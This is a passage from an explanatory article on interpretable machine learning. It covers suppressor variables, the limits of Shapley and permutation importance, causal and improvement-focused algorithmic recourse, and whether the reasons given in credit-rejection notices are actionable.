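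*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) overlooks this proposal when it criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for giving only negative results. Its own impossibility result concerns much simpler functions, in which one group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, and it proposes assigning attributions to groups instead. For example, if f(x) = x1·x2, assigning 1 to the pair describes the model at (1, 1) better than assigning 1/2 to each feature, because neither feature has any effect without the other.

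The theorem does not cover the gradient, which is not complete. In both models above, the gradient correctly gives the direction of a small enough change. The theorem also does not cover comparing attributions across many inputs, since the rule h uses only the attributions at one input.

It also does not apply to simple models. On the lender's score z, a debt ratio of 0.5 has a Shapley value of −0.6, and the average ratio is 0.3. A user who knows that z is linear can divide −0.6 by the difference between the ratios, 0.2, to recover the weight of −3. The sign of the Shapley value alone would not show whether a higher ratio raises or lowers the score. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.2 gets a positive value of 0.3, but a higher ratio would still lower the score.

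Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show what lies between these cases. They consider methods that are complete and linear and that give zero to features the model ignores. For a smooth model, any such method returns

φ(x, f) = gradient × (x − baseline) + remainder

and, if the method also reacts only moderately to small changes in the model, the size of the remainder is limited by how strongly the model curves. For a linear model it is zero. The models in the proof above change abruptly at 4 and 6, and almost all of their attribution is remainder. So the more nearly linear a model is between the baseline and the input, the more safely a user can read an attribution as a statement about local changes, though someone has to check that by evaluating the model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau themselves conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive.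 They keep only linearity and build attributions up from very simple functions, and with one natural choice of starting point they arrive back at the partial dependence plot.

The theorem doesn't make attributions false, either. The 2 in the example is the amount by which the applicant's score exceeds the average, and with more than one feature, Shapley values divide such a difference among the features according to a known rule. This suggests a more favorable view of attribution methods than that of Bordt and colleagues, who count them among the methods without an interpretation. A Shapley value answers a question when its baseline and its definition of missing features are stated, but that may not be the question the user has.

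The phone company's marketing team, for instance, wants to know what happens if it sends fewer emails. An analyst can halve the number of emails in each at-risk customer's record, rerun the model and report how many predicted departures disappear, without computing an importance score. The result describes the model's forecasts, but whether customers would stay depends on why those who received many emails left in the past.

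## Explaining the model and explaining the data

An importance score for the number of emails may describe either the phone company's model or the company's records of past customers. People often assume that one score describes both, but even the best possible model may give a large weight to a feature that has no relation to the target.

### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, which they later retitled *Explainable AI needs formalization*, build their case against popular explanation methods on two small examples. In the simpler one, the data follow

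X1 = Y − X2

where Y is the target and X2 is independent of Y. The best model is f = X1 + X2, which always equals Y. Both features have a weight of 1, although X2 alone is useless for predicting Y.

As an invented illustration, let Y be a patient's body temperature, X2 the number of degrees by which a cold room cools the skin, and X1 the reading of a thermometer on the skin. Fever is equally common in cold and warm rooms. The model adds the cooling back to the reading. There are two ways to raise X2 from 2 to 4:

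| | Reading (X1) | Cooling (X2) | Model output | Body temperature (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 35 | 2 | 37 | 37 |
| A clerk edits X2 in the record | 35 | 4 | 39 | 37 |
| Someone opens a window | 33 | 4 | 37 | 37 |

Editing the record makes the model predict a fever. Opening the window lowers the reading and raises the cooling by the same amount, so the output stays the same, as does the patient's temperature. The output is a function of X2, but across patients it is statistically independent of X2. Haufe and colleagues argue that such cases make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

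X2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by letting the model remove noise from another feature. A nurse can't learn anything about fever from a cooling of 2 degrees alone, but can combine it with a reading of 35 to get the exact temperature. A confounder, by contrast, is associated with the target because it influences both the target and another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders.

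In the other example, Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and no model is perfect:

X1 = Y + H1

X2 = H2

Here H1 and H2 are normally distributed noise with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best linear model has the weights

w1 = α and w2 = −α · c · s1 / s2, with α = 1 / √(1 + (c · s1 / s2)²)

where α only scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. If s1 = s2 = 1 and c = 0.8, the weights are 0.78 and −0.62. A model with X1 alone gets the class right 84% of the time, one with X2 alone 50%, and one with both 95%.

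If someone records X2 in units three times as large, s2 falls to 1/3 and the weights become 0.38 and −0.92. The suppressor's weight is then more than twice the size of the other, so Wilming and colleagues warn that looking only at the top-ranked features does not solve the problem. Putting both features on the same scale would prevent that reversal here but would not bring the suppressor's weight to zero.

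Haufe and colleagues also give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need to subtract the normal value for the patient's age. If that value rises with age, age gets a negative weight, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that older people have a lower risk. In photographs, lighting and weather can act as suppressors in the same way.

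### The statistical association property

Wilming and colleagues work with a minimal definition of importance:

if feature Xj is important, then Xj is not independent of Y

Haufe and colleagues call this the *statistical association property* and consider it necessary, but not sufficient, for most uses of an importance score. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for what common methods return in the two-class example. The table below shows what these methods return in the thermometer example, for the patient with a reading of 35 and a cooling of 2. Temperature and cooling are normally distributed with means of 37 and 1, and each has a standard deviation of 1.

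| Method | Reading (X1) | Cooling (X2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the partial dependence plot | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal Shapley value | −1 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley value | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Slope of the M-plot | 0.5 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0.71 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Only the last three methods satisfy the property. An M-plot shows the average prediction among cases that actually have a given feature value, and FIRM is the standard deviation of that curve. Pattern measures how each feature varies with the model's output.

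LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations also attribute importance to the suppressor. The nearest record with a predicted temperature of 39 has a reading of 36 and a cooling of 3, so half of the suggested change concerns the room.

Wilming and colleagues say the methods that pass do so because they take into account how the features vary together in the data. This isn't enough by itself, because conditional Shapley values also take it into account and still give the cooling credit. Knowing only the cooling leaves the forecast at 37. Knowing only the reading lowers it to 36.5, and adding the cooling brings it back to 37. The cooling's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, 0 and 0.5, which is 0.25.

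The property can also be too strict when applied to one feature at a time. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone is associated with the lamp, so neither could count as important, even though together they determine its state. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a linear problem and that more complex problems still need a clear definition of importance.

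### Why deletion tests miss suppressors

Researchers often test whether an explanation is faithful by deleting the features it ranks highest and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. They may blank out pixels, shuffle a column, or remove a feature and retrain the model. If accuracy drops sharply, they count the explanation as faithful.

Suppressors pass this test. Replacing every patient's cooling with the average, which is 1, raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1. In the two-class example, accuracy falls from 95% to 84%, whether the tester sets the weight of X2 to zero or retrains the model without it. An explanation that gives X2 no importance therefore appears incomplete.

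Deleting a feature lowers a model's accuracy if the feature carries information about the target or if the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. The size of the drop does not show which of these happened. Permutation importance is a deletion test, so it has the same problem in the table. The drop still helps a developer decide which columns can be removed without harming the predictions.

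### Pattern and its extensions

Haufe and other colleagues proposed Pattern for linear models in 2014. A weight shows how to compute the output from the features. Pattern reverses this and measures how much each feature changes, on average, with the output:

aj = Cov(Xj, f) / Var(f)

Pattern gives the cooling zero because its direct contribution to the output cancels its effect on the reading. This result depends on how good the model is. If training had produced X1 + 0.5 · X2, the model would remove only half of the noise, and the cooling would get −0.4. Pattern describes associations with the output, which match associations with the target only if the model has learned to remove the suppressor. If the model is very accurate, an analyst could get much the same information without it by correlating each feature with the target.

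*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to generalized additive models, which sum one curve per feature. Its method, PatternGAM, replaces Xj in the formula with the value of feature j's curve, and f with the model's score before it is converted to a probability. Because the curves can have arbitrary scales, the method also refits each one to the target separately, which flattens the curve of a suppressor.

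In a model of hospital deaths, Clark and colleagues found one feature that the model used although it was not informative about mortality. A second was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction to its association with death. A third predicted death on its own, but the model did not use it alongside the others. The unmodified curves would mislead a doctor about all three.

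Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduce PatternLocal for other models. It starts with a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, and applies the Pattern formula to it, using real training cases weighted by their closeness to the input. Their example has two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d:

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d

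The target is the sign of s1 · s2, so the best model computes the sign of (x1 − x3) · (x2 + x3). Where s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), which gives the suppressor x3 as much credit as x1. PatternLocal scores x3 by its covariance with the local linear model, which is Var(d) · (1 − 2 + 1) = 0.

This calculation assumes that the features vary together near the input as they do in the whole dataset, which may not be true in a narrow neighbourhood. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, though, the importance of x3 was close to zero.

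Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which the class depends on known shapes. It generally highlighted the right pixels better than other explanation methods did. But when the noise was correlated and the shapes moved and rotated, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better, even though they do not use the model. The filters failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, where PatternLocal did better than LIME.

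The methods may perform worse in ordinary use than these results suggest, because the researchers tuned each method's settings on images with known answers, which users rarely have. PatternLocal also needs enough training data near each input, and a given position has to show roughly the same thing in every image, which is realistic for standardized medical scans but not for holiday photographs.

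### True to the model or true to the data

Removing suppressors from an explanation can hide the model's dependence on them. If the room sensor breaks and reports a cooling of 10 degrees, the model adds that to the reading of 35 and predicts a body temperature of 45. The hospital could have foreseen this error from the weight of 1, but not from a score of 0.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* shows in two experiments where each kind of explanation is useful. In one, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional Shapley values, then replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost certain, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly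 how much the score changes when that feature is set to its average. Still, a rejected applicant who asks how the bank's formula treated them needs that number.

The other experiment was about discovering which genes affect a drug response. The researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. Their model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit across the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking by marginal values. Marginal values also recovered more than they had with the Lasso when the researchers switched to an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads the weights across correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional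 values took six hours.

However, conditional values are not always true to the data, because they also credit suppressors. Martin and Haufe (2026) find in *cc-Shapley* that misleading associations can arise with only two features, and that correcting them requires causal knowledge. In one of their examples, which Clark and colleagues also present, ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes. Accounting for the causal relations between the features reverses the sign.

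*True to the Model or True to the Data?* concludes that being true to the model is best for most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this approach separates the model from the setting where people use it, and so helps little in assessing the model's impact on real populations.

Which side is right depends on what the explanation is for. Developers debugging a model, or who need to know what a wrong entry would do, should use explanations that are true to the model. Biologists choosing genes for a laboratory experiment should use explanations that are true to the data. A doctor comparing the highlighted features with medical knowledge should do the same, because the weight on room cooling might otherwise lead the doctor to reject a perfect model.

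An audit for discrimination needs to explain both the model and the data. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using an association between sex and job performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature, such as a test score. The auditor cannot determine which from the weight alone. Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators alike, so their position is close to the one they criticize.

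### Simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes training models that people can read, instead of using explanation methods, when the stakes are high. She argues that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It also criticizes most people for never trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as a black box.

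Using an interpretable model solves the problem of faithfulness, because the model is its own explanation. An applicant can recompute the score, and nobody has to choose between LIME and SHAP to find out what the model did.

Simplicity does not solve the problem of suppressors. The thermometer model is about as simple as a model can be, but a reader would still be wrong to conclude from the weight of 1 on cooling that fever is more common in cold rooms. Haufe and colleagues note that the usual way of reading weights assumes independent features. A sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate, but any of them could be a suppressor.

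Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) show in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that additive models also suffer from several kinds of non-identifiability, so the data may not determine a single set of curves. For example, if two features are always equal, 2 · x1 and x1 + x2 give the same predictions but different accounts of which feature matters. Zhang et al. urge restraint in calling such models interpretable.

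Rudin's proposal still helps with suppressors indirectly. Anyone who knows what the two columns mean can work out from X1 + X2 why the model adds the cooling, which would be much harder with a network of 12,301 parameters. It is unclear how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concedes that their effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. It recommends testing methods on simulated data that resemble the application and have known answers.

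### Explanations as estimates

Researchers can also keep the familiar methods and work out which property of the data they estimate. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, do this by defining a true function

f*(x) = E[Y | X = x]

which is the average target among all cases with the features x. The partial dependence plot and permutation importance of f* are properties of the data-generating process. Nobody can compute them directly, because f* is unknown, but the same quantities for a trained model are estimates of them.

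Such an estimate can be wrong for three reasons. The training method may be biased, so that its models are wrong in the same direction on average. The model also depends on the particular sample it was trained on. And the analyst averages over a limited number of cases. Molnar and colleagues prove that if the training method is unbiased, so is the partial dependence plot, because the plot is an average of predictions and the order of averaging over cases and over models doesn't matter. For permutation importance, their proof also requires squared error as the measure of loss and *conditional* shuffling, which replaces a feature's value only with values plausible given the other features.

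To measure the uncertainty, they train about 15 models on resampled data, compute the explanation for each and average the results. The variance of that average is

(1/m + c) · S²

where m is the number of models, S² is the variance of the results between models, and c is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. The correction c is necessary because the models share data and so resemble each other too much. Suppose 15 models give a feature an average importance of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and each model trains on 63.2% of the data. Without the correction, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.12. With it, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.17.

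In simulations, uncorrected intervals were far too narrow. For the permutation importance of random forests trained on 1,000 cases from a linear process, intervals that should have contained the right value 95% of the time did so only 42% of the time. The correction raised this to 90%, but for linear models it raised the figure only from 25% to 68%. The right value is the average over models the training method could produce, so even a perfect interval does not account for bias. Molnar and colleagues admit that bias is difficult to test for and that some methods, including the Lasso, introduce it on purpose. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) extends the approach to SHAP and to datasets whose missing values have been filled in.

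Molnar and colleagues applied their method to the records of 918 people, some with heart disease. A single random forest ranked cholesterol among the most important features. When they averaged over 15 forests, sex and a measurement from an exercise ECG ranked above it. Only two features had intervals that excluded zero: the type of chest pain and the slope of a segment of the ECG. A researcher who published the single forest's ranking would have reported several features as important when their importance could be due to chance.

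They also warn about unrealistic data points. If an analyst shuffles weight independently of height, the model may have to make a prediction for a person who is 2 metres tall and weighs 4 kilograms. No such person exists, so f* is undefined there, and the estimate may have no true value to approach. The model still returns a number, but no training case constrained it. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that permutation methods give considerable weight to such predictions and can be highly misleading when features depend on each other. Conditional shuffling avoids impossible combinations, but the analyst has to estimate which values are plausible, and the confidence intervals ignore errors in that step.

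Even conditional permutation importance does not satisfy the statistical association property. If we shuffle the cooling only among patients with the same thermometer reading, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1. This result is correct about the data, because the cooling adds information for someone who already knows the reading. "Related to the target" can mean related on its own or related given the other features, and an analyst who wants to be true to the data has to choose between these meanings.

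Neither kind of relation has to be causal. But Zhao and Hastie observe in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that the partial dependence plot has the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data. A plot of predicted departures against the number of emails could therefore show how sending fewer emails would affect departures, but only if the model's other features include the right common causes of emails and departures, and nothing that the emails affect.

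## From a changed input to a changed outcome

Suppose the phone company acts on the analyst's forecast and sends its at-risk customers half as many emails. The customers' new records may not match the ones the analyst edited, because people who get fewer emails may also open fewer offers and call support less often. The model's new predictions may then differ from the forecast, and the number of customers who actually leave may differ from both.

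König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, use the example of a hospital that predicts which visitors have Covid and turns away those at high risk. Three different changes could lower a visitor's predicted risk:

- Someone deletes the cough from the visitor's record. The prediction changes, but nothing happens to the visitor.
- The visitor takes cough drops. The cough goes away, and the record and the prediction change with it, but the visitor is still infected.
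- The visitor gets vaccinated before coming. This lowers the actual risk of infection, and an accurate model predicts a lower risk as a result.

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search only edit records. Inferring from them how an action would affect the prediction or the infection also requires knowledge about causes.

### Recourse in a causal model

Recourse is a set of actions by which a person can turn an unfavourable model decision into a favourable one. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, define it more precisely with a structural causal model. This causal model consists of observed variables, each with a background variable that stands for everything unobserved and an equation that computes the observed variable from its direct causes and its background variable.

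In their example, a bank looks at an applicant's salary and savings, and people save 30% of their salary:

salary := U₁

savings := 0.3 × salary + U₂

The sign := means that the right side determines the left side, not the other way round. An intervention replaces one of the equations. For example, do(salary := 85,000) replaces the first equation and leaves the second in place, so savings respond to the new salary. The intervention do(savings := 30,000) replaces the second equation, so the salary doesn't change.

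The bank approves a loan if salary + 5 × savings reaches 225,000. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 has a score of 200,000 and gets a rejection. To find out what a raise of 10,000 would do, we take three steps:

1. We work out the applicant's background variables from the record. Savings of 25,000 are 2,500 more than 30% of the salary, so U₂ = 2,500.
2. We replace the equation for the salary with salary := 85,000.
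3. We compute the other variables again. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

| Change | Salary | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Edit only the salary | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Edit only the savings | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Act on the salary | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

Each unit of extra salary raises the score by 1 directly and by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings. The applicant therefore needs a raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = 10,000, rather than the 25,000 in the counterfactual that changes only the salary.

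In general, Karimi and colleagues look for the set of actions A that solves

minimize cost(A; x) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

where h is the bank's decision, x is the applicant's present record, and x′ is the record that the three steps produce. A must also be feasible. If the cost of an action is the size of the change divided by the feature's range in the data, the raise of 10,000 costs about half as much as the extra 5,000 of savings. An applicant whose employer never gives raises would need a different cost function.

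Acting on a counterfactual can also fail altogether. Suppose a farming team uses a model to predict rice yields, and a counterfactual gives a higher predicted yield for a field at a higher elevation. A field 100 metres higher may also be about 1°C colder, so its predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the features a counterfactual lists produces the record it describes only if those features don't affect any others.

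A causal model can also describe more precisely what people can change. Nobody can change their race. People can change their credit score, but only through other things, such as salary or savings. They can change their bank balance directly, and in different ways. An applicant who borrows 5,000 from relatives adds to the balance without giving up the habit of saving, so the second equation should stay in place with 5,000 added to it. Replacing the equation would mean that the applicant stops saving.

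Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit records. A model had rated a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as risky. The nearest counterfactual was the same man at 38, which amounts to advising him to wait six years. By their measure, the easiest intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which took 42% less effort. For 50 rejected people, actions based on counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the easiest interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The researchers had assumed which features affect which and fitted the equations by linear regression, so these results depend on how accurate that causal model is.

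### When nobody knows the causal model

The loan calculation assumes that the 0.3 is a causal effect. The bank's records could show savings rising by 0.3 for each unit of salary even if salary had no effect on savings, because family wealth raised both. In that case a raise to 85,000 would leave savings at 25,000, the score would reach only 210,000, and the bank would reject the applicant again. No amount of data on salaries and savings alone could rule this out.

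Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their method is that people rarely know the true causal model. They add that other approaches also make causal assumptions, but don't state them. For example, a bank that advises the applicant to get a salary of 100,000 assumes that savings won't change.

König and colleagues describe a version of recourse for when people know which variables affect which, but not the equations relating them. It requires that no unobserved variable affect two of the observed ones. It estimates the average effect of an action among people who share the features that the action cannot affect. For a visitor considering vaccination, the hospital could group people by postal code but not by symptoms, because vaccination affects symptoms. The visitor would learn how well vaccination works on average for people in that area, which may be quite different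 from how well it would work for that visitor.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that researchers can learn a causal model from data if they assume that there are no such unobserved common causes, but that this assumption can be unrealistic. It also describes an approach that gives bounds on the expected effect of an action instead of a single value. In the loan example, if people save a share s of each extra unit of salary, the applicant needs a raise of 25,000 / (1 + 5s). A bank that knows only that s lies between 0.1 and 0.3 can tell the applicant that a raise of 10,000 might be enough and that one of 16,700 certainly is. The simple counterfactual's raise of 25,000 is the cautious answer in this example, and the only safe one if s could be zero.

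### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

The partial dependence plot of the bank's score against salary is a straight line with a slope of 1, because the analyst changes everyone's salary in the data without changing their savings. In the causal model, a raise increases the score by 2.5 per unit. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show what it calls natural direct effects on a model's output, meaning the effects of changing one feature while the others keep their original values. The paper's alternative, the total dependence plot, uses a causal model to work out how the other features would respond, so its slope here would be 2.5. For savings, both plots have a slope of 5, since savings do not affect salary.

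These slopes describe the bank's score. Zhao and Hastie are interested in the actual outcome. They use Pearl's back-door condition, which has two parts:

1. None of the model's other features is an effect of the feature in the plot.
2. The other features block every back-door path, meaning every chain of causal links between the feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the feature.

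The flu example from the beginning meets this condition. Frailty makes people more likely to get the vaccine and more likely to catch flu, and the vaccine doesn't affect frailty. A model that has learned the right risks from both features predicts a 20% risk for vaccinated people who are frail and 2.5% for vaccinated people who aren't. The partial dependence plot averages these over the whole population, 20% of whom are frail, and gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 6% for the vaccinated. For the unvaccinated it gives 12%. These are the rates the clinic would see if it vaccinated everyone or no one. Averaging only over people who got the vaccine would give a misleading 14.2%.

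Adding features to the model doesn't necessarily make the plot more reliable. If the phone company's model includes the number of spam complaints, and emails cause those complaints, the plot for emails holds the complaints fixed and leaves out part of the harm that emails do. Including a common effect of two variables can even create an association between them.

Zhao and Hastie apply the method to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution does not affect the other features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that those features cover all the common causes. The plots from three kinds of model suggest that pollution makes little difference to prices until it reaches a fairly high level, when prices drop. Zhao and Hastie do not settle whether pollution causes the drop or whether they missed a common cause, and they say their causal assumptions are only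 subjective judgments.

The same data show how a direct effect can differ from a total one. In the raw data, houses farther from Boston's employment centres cost more. But in the plots for distance, which hold the other features fixed, houses closer to the centres are worth more, mainly those that are very close. Both can be true if people like to live near work but dislike the crime that comes with it. The plots are more useful for estimating what a shorter commute is worth, and the raw prices for comparing whole neighbourhoods. Zhao and Hastie recommend using such plots to generate hypotheses, not to replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

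### Changing the outcome

Karimi's formula requires only that the decision change. It would recommend that the Covid visitor buy cough drops, or that the rejected applicant from the first section ask for a higher credit limit, if these were the easiest ways to change the decision. In medicine this could be dangerous. *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that using such recommendations to change the real condition would be irresponsible, because treating a symptom can improve a model's prediction without treating the disease.

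König and colleagues therefore change the constraint:

minimize cost(a, x) subject to P(Y after the action = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as not being infected, and γ is the required probability, for example 0.95. Only actions on causes of Y can satisfy this if the outcome would otherwise be bad, so cough drops are no longer an option.

People who improve still need the model to notice. If the model's average score after the action equals the true probability γ, and the model accepts everyone with a score above t, then

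P(acceptance) ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of the people who follow the advice are accepted. With γ = 0.75, the guaranteed minimum is 50%. The formula holds for an ordinary, optimally trained model if the advice comes from the version that uses group averages. Advice based on a full causal model rests on more accurate predictions than the ordinary model's, because the ordinary model doesn't use the person's earlier record. König and colleagues therefore propose a predictor that does.

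They compared the methods on simulated data, including a hiring example in which a model predicts programming skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Counterfactual explanations and Karimi's method produced only recommendations to improve the applicant's GitHub profile, for instance by adding commits (recorded code changes). Almost none of the applicants who did so became qualified. The improvement-focused method produced recommendations to get a degree or gain experience, which took more effort but reliably made applicants qualified. Every method had correct causal knowledge in the simulations, so the results do not show how the improvement-focused method performs when that knowledge is wrong.

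An applicant might reasonably prefer the easier route of gaming the model. König and colleagues reply that an employer who promises to accept people with improved profiles commits itself to wrong decisions, while one who makes no promise may let applicants waste their effort. They admit that gaming a model can be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose. They also recognize that some people would rather contest a decision than improve. Someone whose predicted Covid risk is high because of their country of origin needs to know the reason, even though it's useless as advice.

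### When many people follow the advice

Companies retrain their models, and the new training data may include people who acted on earlier advice. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study whether the advice still works after retraining. They call a recourse method performatively valid if the best possible retrained model still accepts every record that the original model accepted, regardless of how much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

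Advice can fail this test if it tells people to change an effect of the outcome. In one example, patients in a closed psychiatric facility apply to spend a day outside. The decision depends on a long-term score and a quick examination of the patient's mood that day. Both are centred on zero, and we can take higher values to mean that the patient is safer. The facility averages the two to get the best estimate of safety, and lets out patients whose average is at least zero.

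A patient with a long-term score of −1 and an examination score of −0.5 has an average of −0.75 and has to stay inside. The recourse method recommends giving answers that raise the examination score to 1. If many patients do this, the examination is no longer very informative about them. The retrained model then gives more weight to the long-term score and again rejects patients whose long-term score is negative, including this one.

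The other source of failure is a decision or advice that depends on an effect of the outcome. This is less obvious because it can affect even advice to change a cause. Suppose half of all job applicants have a degree, and applicants' autonomy, which the company can't observe, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but only the qualified are among those without one. The company accepts anyone whose probability of being qualified is at least one half.

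The model accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified, and rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, whose autonomy is at most 0.55. If all the rejected applicants get a degree, only the 18% with an autonomy above 0.45 (0.10 / 0.55) become qualified. Their records now look the same as those of everyone else with a degree. If the new degree holders make up 20% of the new training data, the share of qualified people among applicants with a degree falls to 43%, and the retrained model rejects all of them, including those who had a degree from the start.

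The example also shows how partial causal knowledge can make a recommendation look better than it is. A company with the full causal model would know that a degree gives these applicants only an 18% chance of qualifying, and could decide not to recommend it. The version that uses group averages would give an estimate of 55%, because autonomy is unobserved and a degree affects GitHub activity, so no feature is left to narrow down the group.

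König and colleagues prove that advice to change only the causes of an outcome stays valid if either of two further assumptions holds. Either the unobserved influences are drawn afresh each time, as the weather or the choice of exam questions might be, or they stay the same but enter the equations in a simple way, for example as a term added to a linear function.

The researchers retrained models on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. They used five kinds of artificial data and a real dataset on college students, for which they assumed a causal graph. On the college data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual explanations or Karimi's method dropped by nearly 80%. With improvement-focused recourse, the rate did not change in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the results show how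 badly the advice can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Reasons in rejection letters

Most rejected applicants get a list of reasons and no recommended action. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send an adverse action notice giving the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) explain in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that these notices are meant to reveal discrimination, help people correct errors in their records, and show them how to get a better decision in future. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommends listing up to four reasons. Many lenders score the features with SHAP or LIME and list the highest-scoring ones.

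Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. On request, whoever uses the system must clearly explain its role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness, but the Act does not require a lender to say which changes would lead to approval. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, so that date may have changed.

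Cheon and colleagues measure whether the listed reasons could help someone get approved. The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of feasible changes to it that would lead to approval:

μⱼ(x) = P(f(x + a) = approval), with a drawn at random from the feasible actions on feature j

An action changes one feature, along with any others that must change as a result. For example, the age of an account can't increase unless its owner gets older too. A feature's score is the share of possible actions on it that lead to approval. In one illustration, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is rejected. The model would approve the same applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a score of 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it has a score of 1. Age has a score of 0 because nobody can choose to change it.

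They trained models on three public datasets: 5,842 people with home equity credit lines, 1,000 German loan applicants and 120,268 borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit competition. For each rejected person, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores and checked whether any feasible change to just one of those features would lead to approval.

| Dataset and model | No single-feature change works | All SHAP reasons unresponsive | All LIME reasons unresponsive |
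|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 59.0% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 74.7% | 82.3% | 93.2% |
| German, logistic regression | 25.8% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| German, boosted trees | 31.8% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 27.6% | 46.8% | 65.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 24.0% | 43.3% | 41.8% |

The first column of percentages gives the share of people whom no list of separate changes could have helped. On the home equity data, they account for most of the failures. On the German data, most people could have been approved by changing one feature, but with logistic regression SHAP never listed such a feature. Leaving out features that nobody can change helps only partly. With SHAP and logistic regression, it lowers the share of useless lists from 100% to 65.1% on the German data and from 77.3% to 70.3% on the home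 equity data.

Some people in the first column could still get approved by changing several features at once. No feasible change works for the others, who made up 22.2% of rejected applicants with logistic regression on the home equity data and 53.1% with boosted trees.

SHAP and LIME were not designed to find such changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values are not even guaranteed to show which way a feature should change. The study's estimates are also optimistic about what people can do, because Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. For example, they counted a salary increase as feasible whether or not the person's employer would agree to it.

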